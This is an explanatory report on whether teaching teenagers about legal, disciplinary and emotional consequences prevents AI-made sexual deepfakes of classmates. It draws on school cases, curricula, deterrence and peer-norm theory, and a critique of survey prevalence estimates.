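# Does teaching teenagers about consequences prevent AI-made sexual images of classmates?

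## AI-made sexual images of classmates and what schools teach about them

An AI-made sexual image, or sexual deepfake, is a nude or sexual image of a real person made with generative AI without that person's consent. A nudification tool is an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Making a convincing fake took some technical skill until a few years ago but now takes none, according to Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University interviewed by Hollingsworth (2026) in *AP report*. Image-based sexual abuse is making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual image of someone without their consent. The term covers both sexual deepfakes and real images, such as a nude that a former boyfriend passes round.

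Some teenagers have used AI to make sexual images of their classmates, and schools in the United States and England have begun to respond with lessons and written rules. Much of this response is consequence education, which teaches pupils about the legal penalties, school discipline and harm to the victim that follow from an act. The hope is that pupils who understand these consequences will not make the images, or at least not share them.

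A case from Thibodaux, Louisiana, illustrates the difficulties such lessons face. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy showing an AI-generated nude image...*, report that on the morning of 26 August 2025 a girl and two friends told the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School that AI-generated nudes were circulating. The girls had heard about the pictures from boys but had not seen them. They accused a classmate and two pupils from other schools of making the images and spreading them on Snapchat, where messages vanish seconds after viewing, and possibly on TikTok. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing. No pupil confessed, and the principal doubted that the pictures existed.

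That afternoon, the girl saw a boy on the school bus showing the images to a friend. The superintendent later told the school board that the bus video showed at least half a dozen pupils circulating them. The girl hit the boy and urged others to join in. The district expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks out of the school. Investigators found fake nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults. The sheriff's department charged two boys, each with ten counts of unlawful dissemination of AI-created images. Hollingsworth reports that this is believed to be the first prosecution under a new state law. The district disputes parts of this account. It told CBS News that staff began investigating at once, and the superintendent called the public version one-sided.

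A lesson might prevent at least four different acts: making the images or asking someone else to, keeping them on a phone, showing them to a friend, and forwarding them or passing them on. Pupils make these decisions in different circumstances. A pupil can take their time making an image alone, but a pupil who is shown one on a bus has a second or two to decide whether to look, laugh or pass the phone along, with friends watching. Showing an image on a screen also leaves no message for an adult to find later.

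One pupil can make images of ten people, so a lesson that stopped that pupil could spare ten victims. But a lesson that persuaded one of the six pupils on the bus to put the phone away might have spared nobody. Perpetration (how many pupils commit the abuse) and victimisation (how many suffer it) therefore need not move together, and it matters which one a study counts. It also matters which act the study counts. The charges in Thibodaux were for dissemination, and a programme could well reduce forwarding without changing the number of pupils who make the images.

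### What schools now teach

Many schools teach nothing on the subject, or did until very recently. Hollingsworth and Brook learned from a records request that the Louisiana district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018 and that its AI guidance dealt mainly with schoolwork. In a survey reported by the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, more than 60% of teachers said their school had shared no policy or procedure on AI-generated sexual imagery. Only 27% of American teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey recalled a teacher ever talking with them about using AI safely, according to CSBA's *Common Sense Media announces new AI curriculum and survey findings*. As late as November 2026, Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* reported survey data showing that many educators knew little about the risk.

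Common Sense Education's *Deepfake Nudes & Consent* is probably typical of the gentler lessons available. Common Sense, a US nonprofit that publishes free teaching materials, wrote it with Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. The lesson lasts 45 minutes and comes with two videos, slides and handouts. It has three objectives: pupils learn to explain what deepfake nudes are, describe why creating or sharing them without permission violates consent and does harm, and work through a dilemma about one that is already circulating, considering how to support the victim and respond. None covers the law or school punishment. The dilemma puts pupils in the position of someone who comes across an image. Most are likely to be in that position if it ever happens, but it is quite different from that of the pupil who makes one. For younger pupils, Common Sense Education's *Deepfakes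 & Consent*, a grade 8 lesson (ages 13 to 14), treats altered images more generally, as a matter of trust, respect and personal boundaries.

American school districts have put more emphasis on penalties. Illinois passed a law directing all its schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies. For *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, Banerji (2026) interviewed Daniel Krause, principal of Willowbrook High School near Chicago, whose district added to its policy a definition of deepfakes and the legal consequences of creating and sharing them. The policy now states that doing so without consent is a criminal offence. In Illinois, creating, possessing or distributing an AI-generated sexual image that appears to show a minor can bring felony charges, according to Capitol News Illinois.

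Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, explained the reasoning behind such policies to Banerji: "Hopefully, by telling people that, they might be less inclined to do it." This reasoning relies on deterrence, the prevention of an act through fear of punishment, and Woelfel expresses it only as a hope. Woelfel also wants policies to tell pupils whom to report an image to, and thinks a school's first reaction to a report affects how the victim recovers. Jeff Wardle, principal of Buffalo Grove High School in the same state, is trying a different approach and wants pupils themselves to tell each other that "we don't do that here". This message is about what other pupils will accept, so it might work even on a pupil who doesn't fear the police.

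England has gone furthest in making the teaching compulsory. The Department for Education's *RSHE statutory guidance* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2026, sets out what schools should cover in relationships, sex and health education. Schools need good reasons not to do what the department says they should, according to its page *Relationships and sex education (RSE) and health education*. By the end of secondary school, pupils should know that keeping or forwarding a sexual image of someone under 18 is a crime, even if the image is AI-generated, and that acquiring or generating one can lead to criminal charges and imprisonment. They should also learn how common deepfakes are, what harm they cause and how to spot them.

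Alongside the warnings, the Department for Education says pupils should understand that they will not be in trouble, at school or with the police, for seeking help when someone has shared an image of them. This reassurance makes sense because a pupil who has heard mainly about crime and prison may wonder whether reporting is safe. The guidance sets a deadline for teaching this but lets schools choose the age. The girl in Thibodaux was 13, so a school that waited until pupils were 15 would be teaching some of them after such an incident had happened.

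The PSHE Association, England's membership body for teachers of personal and social education, has launched lesson plans on sexual deepfakes with Home Office support. According to *New deepfake lessons to help safeguard children against AI-generated sexual imagery* (2026), secondary pupils learn the law on creating and sharing sexual deepfakes, where victims can get help, and the motives, consequences and harms involved. They also practise ways to pause and think before acting, a practical skill of a kind that is unusual among the materials described here. A preparatory version for the last years of primary school covers online risks in general.

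The UK government published a strategy on violence against women and girls in December 2025. Its action plan, the Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025), commits £3 million over two years to training teachers for the new curriculum and £5 million to pilots in which outside organisations teach about healthy relationships. By 2029 every state-funded secondary school in England is to have a "credible offer" of such education, though schools may choose between ordinary lessons, outside providers and mentoring. A separate pilot for young people who already behave harmfully is due to begin in September 2026. The plan also describes a new offence in English law of creating a sexual deepfake without consent, or asking someone else to create one.

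The End Violence Against Women Coalition, a group of British campaigning organisations, welcomed the attention to prevention but warned in *Government's landmark VAWG strategy published* that the £3 million budget "will barely touch the surface" of what schools need. The strategy, the Home Office's *Freedom from Violence and Abuse* (2025), bases its case for lessons on an international review by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence. The review found that teaching aimed at preventing relationship violence could reduce it among young couples by an average of 17%. That finding does not cover a boy who makes a fake nude of a girl he has never dated. The government seems to accept that the best way to teach these subjects is still unknown, because its announcement, *VAWG strategy to better protect children from misogyny and abuse*, promises research to identify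 it.

### Law, discipline and harm

These materials combine three kinds of consequence, and each would have to work in its own way.

Thorn's *No to nudifying tools* found that one in five young people believed it is legal to create a deepfake nude of someone else, even if the person is a minor. Teaching them the law can correct that mistake, and some might stop as a result. The other four in five include pupils who already know it is illegal. A lesson can only remind them of the law or persuade them that punishment is more likely or more severe than they thought.

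School discipline is closer to pupils' daily lives than a prosecution and potentially much faster. Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, told Hollingsworth that schools should update their deepfake policies and explain them better, because pupils who think staff are unaware of the problem may feel they can act without being punished. But pupils also learn from what they see. In Thibodaux they saw a victim expelled, while the first boy was charged three weeks after the fight, and the district said that federal privacy law barred it from discussing any pupil's disciplinary record. The same restriction would apply to a school that did punish the maker of an image, so classmates might never learn of the punishment. Some rules may also have gaps. NCTV17's *AI concerns linger in Naperville District 203 as student behavior policies refreshed* reports a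 worry in another Illinois district that neither mandatory reporting nor the cyberbullying rules cover these images, because they are fake.

Harm to the victim is the one consequence that does not depend on anybody getting caught. Teaching about it is meant to change beliefs about the act itself, such as the belief that a fake picture cannot really hurt. In Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 16% of teenagers either dismissed the threat or thought it depended on the context. The Common Sense lesson, which teaches that the harm is real even when the image is fake, is well suited to these pupils. A vivid account of the victim's distress may not discourage a pupil who wants to humiliate someone, because that pupil already expects the image to hurt.

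Most of the programmes mix the strands and add advice on getting help or speaking up, so a trial of a whole programme cannot show which part caused any effect. If the PSHE Association's lessons were found to reduce the behaviour, the reason might be the teaching about the law, the account of harm or the practice in pausing. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give different versions of the lessons to different groups of pupils.

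### How researchers measure prevention

Evaluations of school programmes measure four kinds of outcome. Knowledge is whether pupils can state the facts, for example that making a sexual deepfake of a classmate is a crime. Attitudes are what pupils think of the act, such as how far they agree that a fake nude is only a joke. Intentions are what pupils expect to do, for instance if a friend sends them such an image. Behaviour is what they have done, or had done to them, over some period. The first three are much easier to measure because a teacher can hand out a questionnaire at the end of the lesson, whereas changes in behaviour take months to appear.

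Gains in the first three do not necessarily lead to gains in the fourth. Pupils who have just had the lesson know which answer the adults want. Intentions formed in a quiet classroom may not last on a crowded bus. Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 20 of a school's 1,000 pupils would make or share such an image. If only the other 980 come to disapprove a little more strongly, the school's average attitude improves but the number of images stays the same.

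Thorn found a similar gap between what young people said they would do and what victims did. Among young people who had not been victims, 62% said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake nude of them. Among actual victims, 34% had done so. The comparison is imperfect because victims may differ from other teenagers in ways that also affect whom they confide in. It also concerns reporting the images rather than making them. Still, measuring only intentions would have produced a figure nearly twice as high as the share of victims who told a parent.

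When researchers do measure behaviour, they usually express the result in one of two ways. The standardised mean difference, written g, suits outcomes that come as a score. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)] × (programme average − comparison average) / pooled standard deviation

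Here N is the total number of pupils. In a hypothetical example, 200 pupils fill in a questionnaire on how often they have bullied someone online. The programme group averages 2.4 points and the comparison group 3.0, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The difference is −0.6, and dividing by 3.0 gives −0.2. The correction factor is 0.996, so g is still about −0.2, which is a small effect by convention. Some reviews reverse the sign, so that a positive g means less bullying. If scores followed a bell curve, about 58% of the comparison group would bully more than the average pupil in the programme group. Real bullying scores cluster at zero, however, and the same g could mean that many pupils bullied slightly less or that a few stopped altogether.

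The odds ratio suits outcomes with a yes or no answer, such as whether a pupil has shared a sexual image of someone without consent in the past year. If 50 of 1,000 pupils in the comparison group have done it, the odds are 50 to 950, or 0.053. If 40 of 1,000 in the programme group have, the odds are 40 to 960, or 0.042. Dividing the programme group's odds by the comparison group's gives an odds ratio of 0.79. An odds ratio below 1 means the act is less common in the programme group. When the act is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.80 in this example. The two measures differ more when the act is common. If the counts were 400 and 500 instead of 40 and 50, the ratio of the rates would still be 0.80, but the odds ratio would be 0.67.

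An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the act was to begin with. A value of 0.79 means ten fewer offenders per 1,000 pupils in the example above, but only about two fewer if the act started at ten per 1,000. Rare acts are hard to study because a trial records few cases. With 40 cases against 50 in a trial of 2,000 pupils, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 0.52 to 1.21. So even with a drop of a fifth, the trial could not rule out that the programme did nothing or did some harm.

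In practice the uncertainty is larger still, because researchers can seldom assign individual pupils to a programme. Teachers teach whole classes, and pupils talk to each other afterwards. Researchers therefore use cluster-randomised trials, in which they assign entire classes or schools at random. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, since schools that volunteer for a programme may already differ from schools that do not. But pupils in one school resemble each other, so an extra pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ (the intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between schools. With 20 schools of 100 pupils and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 3, so 2,000 pupils provide as much information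 as about 670 independent ones. The confidence interval in the example widens to between 0.38 and 1.65. Image abuse may cluster more than most behaviour, since one set of pictures can involve many pupils from the same school. An analysis that ignores the clustering will make the results look far more certain than they are.

Nearly all of these data come from self-report, usually anonymous questionnaires about what pupils have done or suffered. The alternative is official records, which can be poor, as the Thibodaux case suggests. The school's own inquiry had found no pictures by two o'clock on the day in question. But self-report has a particular weakness in trials of consequence education. Pupils who have just learned that an act is a crime have a new reason to deny it, even on an anonymous form. If more of them lie in the programme group than in the comparison group, the programme will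 seem to work when it has not. Pupils who have learned to recognise abuse may also report incidents they would earlier have shrugged off, making the programme seem harmful.

Asking pupils whether they have been victims avoids the first problem, because victims have less reason to hide what someone else did. But a person can be a victim of AI-made images without knowing it. When the 13-year-old in Thibodaux went to the counsellor that morning to support her friends, she did not yet realise that there were images of her too, so she would have answered "no" if a researcher had surveyed her then.

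## How threats of punishment and changes in peer norms could each prevent abuse

Woelfel's hope rests on deterrence, an old theory of why people obey the law. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its costs. Wardle's approach is based on a different idea, that people look to those around them when deciding how to act. Lessons on the victim's distress depend on people holding back when they see clearly that they would be hurting someone. Each idea could hold for some pupils and some acts but not others.

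### The deterrence calculation

In the simplest version of the theory, a pupil refrains when

p × C × d > B

Here p is the chance of getting caught, as the pupil sees it (certainty), and C is how bad the pupil expects the consequences to be (severity). The discount d is 1 if the consequences would follow at once and gets closer to 0 the later they would come (swiftness). B is what the pupil expects to gain, such as laughs, revenge or satisfied curiosity. The terms on the left are all beliefs, so a prison sentence that no pupil has heard of adds nothing to C.

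Suppose a boy at home is deciding whether to send a fake nude of a classmate to a group chat. The numbers here are invented. He expects 4 units of enjoyment from sending it. He rates serious trouble as 100 units of harm to himself, but it would come weeks later, so d is 0.5. He thinks the chance of getting caught is 1 in 100. The left side is 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5, far less than 4, so he sends the picture. If a lesson on criminal charges convinces him that the consequences would be twice as bad, the left side rises to 1.0 and he still sends it. To stop him through severity alone, the lesson would have to make the consequences seem more than eight times as bad as he first thought.

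If he had put his chance of getting caught at 5%, the same lesson would have worked, because doubling the penalty raises the expected penalty from 2.5 to 5. At 20%, he would not have sent the picture even without the lesson. So a harsher penalty changes the decision only for pupils who are already close to being deterred.

In the formula, doubling p, the certainty of punishment, has the same effect as doubling C, its severity. In practice, though, p has much more room to rise. A school might conceivably raise pupils' estimate of p from 1% to 20%, but it can hardly make expulsion seem twenty times worse than it already does.

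The criminologist Daniel Nagin gives another reason in *Deterrence*, drawing on his reviews of the research. He concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences. Much of the harm an arrest does to the offender is informal, such as the reaction of family and friends, and it happens whatever the court decides later. Suppose that 80 of the boy's 100 units come from his parents' and classmates' reactions. The other 20 come from a formal punishment of 40 units that he thinks he has an even chance of receiving if caught. Doubling the formal punishment then raises C only from 100 to 120, and the left side from 0.5 to 0.6. Doubling the chance of getting caught still raises the left side to 1.0.

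Much of the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes from changes in policing. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but crimes that patrols seldom see, such as fraud, changed less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visibly present, more than by investigating afterwards. A penalty also has to be somewhat severe. He cites an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. But he finds that lengthening sentences that are already long deters little further crime. Researchers have studied swiftness much less than certainty or severity, and even in theory its effect is unclear because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

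These findings mostly concern adults, police and prisons, so they apply only loosely to schools, but they suggest a weakness in lessons about penalties. According to the National Institute of Justice, policies that rely on severe punishment fail partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A lesson can teach students the penalties, but this raises the punishment they expect if caught (C) and leaves their perceived chance of being caught (p) largely unchanged. Even severe punishment deters poorly when people think they are unlikely to be caught. In Thibodaux, pupils passed the images round even though the bus had a video camera.

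To make punishment seem likely, a school has to convince pupils that classmates will report them and that adults will then act, but pupils may learn from experience that this doesn't happen. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with fifteen adult victims and ten Australian adults who had made and shared sexual deepfakes. None of the ten had faced legal sanctions. Three of the victims had tried to report to the police, who took no action.

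### Adolescents and the presence of friends

In many situations, a 14-year-old would make this calculation about as well as an adult. STEPS for Youth (2026), a research summary hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, describes adolescent and adult decision-making as quite similar in many contexts, with larger differences under stress, in ambiguous situations and around peers. The summary also links adolescents' sensitivity to rewards to their skill as learners. That skill could work against a school, because a pupil who shares one picture, gets a laugh and hears nothing more learns to expect a low chance of punishment (p) and a real benefit (B).

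In *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking* (2008), the psychologist Laurence Steinberg proposed that changes in the brain around puberty make teenagers seek rewards more, especially when they are with peers, while self-control matures more slowly. In the formula, friends raise B, and the pupil gives less weight to future negative consequences.

In the best-known experiment behind this account, Margo Gardner and Steinberg tested 306 people aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and over (*Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, 2005). They randomly assigned each person to do the tasks alone or with two others of the same age. In groups, people took more risks and focused more on benefits than on drawbacks. In the youngest group, those with peers in the room scored about twice as high on a measure of risky driving as those who were alone. In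 the middle group, those with peers took roughly 50% more risk, and in the oldest group, peers made no difference.

Later results are less consistent. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*, describe the experimental findings as mixed. Lorenz and Kray (2022), in *Explore with Me*, had 184 young people aged 8 to 18 inflate a virtual balloon, knowing each pump could earn them more or burst it. Participants took fewer risks when a peer was watching, although they explored more. Across experiments, young people still tend on average to take more risks with peers present, but a game with points is very different from humiliating a classmate, and friends in a laboratory may not care whether a participant takes risks in the game.

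If Steinberg is broadly right, friends could undo a lesson that had worked. Suppose that after the lesson, the boy rates the expected harm to himself from punishment at 5 and his expected enjoyment from sending the picture at 4. Alone, he refrains. With two friends egging him on, the expected enjoyment might rise to 8, and he would send the picture even though he remembered the lesson. But this assumes that his friends would be amused. If he expected them to be disgusted, their presence would discourage him.

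### Norms and pluralistic ignorance

Two kinds of belief shape what a pupil expects from friends. A descriptive norm is a belief about what peers do, for example that many boys in the year have tried a nudification tool. An injunctive norm is a belief about what peers approve of or condemn. Pupils can believe both that an act is common and that most people look down on it. Both kinds of norm refer to a reference group, the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to the pupil. For a 14-year-old boy, this may be five friends in a group chat, in which case a national poll or the views of the girls in his class may have little influence on him.

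These beliefs can be wrong and still persist. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately disapprove of something but think the others accept it. Each keeps quiet to avoid standing out, and the others take the silence for approval. One man whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed said that when he shared deepfakes with his friends, "No one said, 'don't send that'." He concluded that it was accepted behaviour. He may have been right, or some of his friends may have been uncomfortable but said nothing.

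Correcting the boy's belief about how his friends would react could change his decision without any adult catching him. Suppose his 4 units of enjoyment come entirely from the five friends in his chat. He thinks four of them will laugh, which adds 2 units each, and one will think less of him, which subtracts 4, so the total is 4 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 4. If he learned that only one would be amused and four would think less of him, the total would be 1 × 2 − 4 × 4 = −14. He would then have no reason to send the picture even if he were sure of escaping punishment.

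Friends who disapprove in private may laugh in public, and then the sender still gets his 4 units. The correction therefore has to reach the audience as well as the sender, so that someone who dislikes the picture feels safe saying so. Once one friend objects, others find it easier to object, so a norm message might spread beyond the pupils who hear it. A warning about prison is less likely to spread this way.

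It is unclear whether teenagers misjudge each other's views on this subject. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Among those who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% agreed that making it of someone without permission should be illegal. Yet 66% thought that most teenagers do not understand the implications of such content, so they may have a lower opinion of their peers than those peers' own answers justify. Asking the same pupils for their own views and their estimates of their friends' views would test this directly.

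To Vima's *AI Fake Nudes Are Now a Frightening Reality for Teens* reports a survey in which about 60% of students believed that their peers would use AI to make fake nudes. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 8% of teenagers said they had made AI sexual content, and that figure includes pictures of fictional characters. The gap could reflect differences in the samples and questions rather than a large misperception. A pupil who knows of one culprit could also correctly say that peers would do it.

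Bursztyn and Yang (2022) pooled field studies in *Misperceptions About Others* and found that misjudging what other people think is widespread, and that the errors are larger when people judge members of other groups. Correcting these errors usually changes people's beliefs but only sometimes their behaviour. People also tend to assume that others share their attitudes, so the pupils who most enjoy the images may also overestimate their friends' approval the most.

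The peer-norms approach depends on peers actually disapproving of the images. In the Common Sense Media survey, 72% of girls and 57% of boys agreed strongly that making such content without permission should be illegal. In a friendship group that does find the pictures funny, an honest survey would only confirm this. Flynn and colleagues describe an online community in which up to 20 people edited and circulated a woman's images. A couple of them raised concerns, but these did not sway the rest, who decided that she was "fair game".

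### Empathy and moral disengagement

Guilt could stop a pupil even if neither staff nor friends would ever find out. It can be added to the left side of the formula as a deterrent, G, that does not depend on p. Treating guilt as something to be weighed may misdescribe people who would never consider the act, but it helps show how guilt can fail to deter. A pupil may believe that hurting people is wrong and still feel almost no guilt, because he does not think he is hurting anyone.

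Psychologists call this moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off their own standards. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza had described a similar idea in 1957, which they called techniques of neutralisation. They listed five techniques, and Flynn and colleagues found versions of most of them in their interviews. People denied responsibility by pointing to how easy AI had made it, and denied injury by calling the result a joke. They denied that there was a real victim by saying that an ex-partner deserved it or that a woman had put her own pictures online. Some appealed to a higher loyalty, such as fitting in with friends, and a few condemned their critics as oversensitive.

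It is especially easy to deny that AI-made images hurt anyone, because the body in the picture is not the victim's. A 17-year-old girl in the Common Sense Media study described people who reason that "it's not really the person, so it's OK". In the same study, 23% of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content agreed that it is less harmful than real pornography because no one gets hurt. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 102 respondents saw no harm to the person depicted, and the most common reason they gave was that the image is fake.

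A general lesson on harm may not influence people who excuse their own behaviour. One of the men in the Australian interviews accepted that some people could find such an image compromising, but said that in his case "it was fine". He could have agreed with everything in such a lesson and still made the picture. A lesson would have to address such excuses directly, for instance by having pupils discuss a case in which the sender insists that everyone knew it was a joke.

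Thorn asked the 194 respondents who doubted that the images were harmful, or thought it depended, what would make them more likely to see the harm. Forty per cent chose viewers believing the image was real, and 33% chose being unable to remove it from the internet. A teacher can explain both points. Thirty-two per cent were not sure what would change their minds.

The weak point of this account is the order of events. Sykes and Matza thought that the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. But people interviewed months or years later have good reason to invent an excuse during the interview. If the excuses come after the act, taking them away will make offenders feel worse without preventing anything. Interviews after the act cannot show which came first, so researchers would have to ask pupils what they believe and then follow them to see who offends.

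### What each account predicts

The three accounts give different answers to the question of which pupils and which acts a successful lesson would change.

| | Fear of punishment | Peer norms | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image alone and keeping it | Little change, since discovery seems unlikely | Little change, except among pupils who make images to show off | Fewer images, since guilt needs no witness |
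| Sending or showing it to friends | Less, if pupils expect someone to report them | The largest fall, since friends supply the reward | Less, unless "it was a joke" survives the lesson |
| How remaining offenders adapt | They move to vanishing messages or show the image on a screen | They share only with friends who approve | They choose targets they think deserve it |
| Pupils most likely to change | Those who have much to lose and come to expect discovery | Those who overestimated their friends' approval | Those who thought a fake could not hurt |

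Images made in private are the hardest for either threats of punishment or peer norms to prevent. They matter even when the maker intends to show nobody. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that AI tools turn what might have stayed a sexual thought about a classmate into a file that can leak. Norms against making these images may also be weaker than norms against sharing them. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, gave adults short scenarios and found that their judgments varied with who the target was and how the image was used. A message that "nearly everyone here condemns this" could therefore be true of sharing but less true of making.

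However, making and sharing overlap. All ten offenders whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had done both. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,231 adults by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues. Those who had made sexual deepfakes most often said that they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. If teenagers are similar, a change in norms would remove the motive to show off but not the motive to experiment. A trial that found less making as well as less sharing would therefore not rule out norms as the cause, although a fall in images that nobody else ever saw would point towards guilt.

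To tell these explanations apart, a trial has to measure the beliefs that the lesson was meant to change as well as count the images. For deterrence, researchers could ask pupils how likely staff would be to find out who had made an image. For norms, they could ask what share of their friends would think less of the sender, and for disengagement, whether a picture can hurt someone if everybody knows it is fake. They should ask before the lesson, soon afterwards and again when they measure behaviour some months later, because a belief that fades within a week is unlikely to protect anyone by then.

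A study by the economist Randi Hjalmarsson, which Nagin describes, shows why it matters to measure both beliefs about punishment and crime itself. In American states, young offenders pass from juvenile to adult courts at a set age, and the penalties rise. Using survey data, Hjalmarsson found that young men noticed the change. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points. But Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. The threat would have looked successful if the study had measured only beliefs, and data on crime alone could not have shown whether the young men had missed the change or had noticed it and carried on.

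The same reasoning applies to a school. If a lesson does not change pupils' estimate of the risk of being caught, it has failed to teach that risk and has not tested the theory that fear of punishment prevents abuse. If their estimate rises but their behaviour stays the same, either the rise was too small or these pupils do not base their decisions on that risk, and repeating the lesson more forcefully is unlikely to help. If abuse falls although pupils do not think they are more likely to be caught, fear of punishment probably did not cause the fall, even if the programme consisted mostly of warnings.

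## What surveys and interviews show about who makes the images and why

Survey estimates of the share of American teenagers who have used AI to make a sexual image of a real person range from 1% to 55%. At 1%, a school of 1,000 pupils would have about ten who had made such an image, and a lesson would have to change the behavior of a small minority. A teacher could not honestly tell a class that few of their peers do this if the true figure were 55%. Only part of the gap arises because the two figures count different acts.

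### Why the surveys disagree

Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025 for *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*. Of these teenagers, 55.3% had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves. A teenager who does this out of curiosity has not abused anybody. Schools mainly want to stop pupils from making images of classmates without permission. Steel gives no percentage for this in the article's main text and reports only that boys had done it more than girls.

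The lowest figures come from two surveys by Thorn. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) covered 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. Thorn asked only the 657 who were 13 or older whether they had made a sexual deepfake of someone else. It had asked the same question a year earlier for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025).

| Survey | Respondents aged 13 to 17 | Had made an image | Someone had made an image of them |
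|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 | 1% (of someone else) | 6% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 | 55.3% (of themselves) | 36.3% (without consent) |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 | 2% (of someone else) | 4% |

In the last column, Steel's figure is six to nine times as high as Thorn's, even though that column covers much the same experience in all three surveys.

Other findings make Steel's numbers hard to believe. In Thorn's 2024 survey, carried out about three months earlier, only 8% of teenagers personally knew anyone who had made a deepfake nude of themselves as a minor. If more than half of teenagers had done so, far more than 8% should have known someone who had, even allowing for secrecy. Steel also found that 44% had shared a nudified image of themselves. In Thorn's 2025 survey, only 11% of teenagers had ever shared a nude photo or video of themselves. Steel cites a meta-analysis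 of earlier sexting research that put the figure at 14.8%.

How Steel's survey recruited respondents may explain some of this. Qualtrics, a survey company, approached parents on its panel and showed them the questions in advance. Of 9,098 parents, 967 (about 11%) agreed to let their child take part. Parents who let a 13-year-old answer questions about naked images probably differ from parents who don't, as Steel acknowledges. In the most extreme case, if none of the other parents' children had ever made an image, the rate among all the families approached would be about 6% instead of 55%. Nobody knows how far the true rate is from 6%, or even whether the families who agreed had higher rates than the rest.

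Some respondents may also have been unreliable. Of the 936 teenagers who agreed to continue, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although their parents had put them forward as suitable. Steel excluded them, along with 115 who did not finish or failed other checks. But if some of the 264 were clicking at random to collect the panel's reward, others doing the same would have picked an eligible age by luck and stayed in the sample.

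Random clicking matters a great deal in this survey because of its answer scale. Respondents chose from five options, running from "never" to "on a regular basis", and four of the five count as having done it. Someone who picks at random will therefore appear to be a maker 80% of the time. If c is the share of respondents who answer this way and t is the true rate among the others, then

measured rate = (1 − c) × t + c × 0.8

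If the true rate were 2% and one in ten respondents clicked at random, the survey would report 9.8%, nearly five times the true rate. Random clicking could produce a figure of 55% only if about two-thirds of the sample did it, which is implausible after attention checks. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Steel defined nudification tools as software that "shows what individuals might look like without clothing", and a teenager might have counted a joke filter or an app for trying on swimwear.

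Thorn's surveys have weaknesses too. They also draw on opt-in panels and need a parent's consent, and they ask young people to admit to something that many of them know is a crime. Thorn thinks underreporting is likely. Only about 13 teenagers make up the 2% of 657, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 3%. Common Sense Media found 8%, but that includes images of fictional characters. On balance, the share of American teenagers who have made a sexual deepfake of someone else is probably in the low single digits, and Steel's 55% should not be used as an estimate of it.

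Steel found that rates did not differ significantly between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so he recommends that lessons begin before 13. Education Week (2024) reports similar advice to begin in elementary school. There may be good reasons to start early, but the similarity in rates is weak evidence for doing so. Nudification tools had become easy to find only recently, so older teenagers had not had many more years than younger ones to try them. The similar rates could mean that pupils of all ages started at about the same time, rather than that most of those who will ever try the tools have done so by 13.

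### What pupils have heard, seen and forwarded

More pupils report hearing about AI-made sexual images than report making them. Common Sense Media reports that 12% of high school students in the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. In a 2023 Thorn survey of 1,040 minors, 11% thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. These figures could occur even if very few pupils make the images. If one pupil in a school of 1,000 makes an image and everyone hears about it, 0.1% of pupils have made one but 100% have heard of one.

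The images may also depict teachers. A report quoted in 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes* found that teachers thought they and their colleagues were nearly as likely as students to be depicted.

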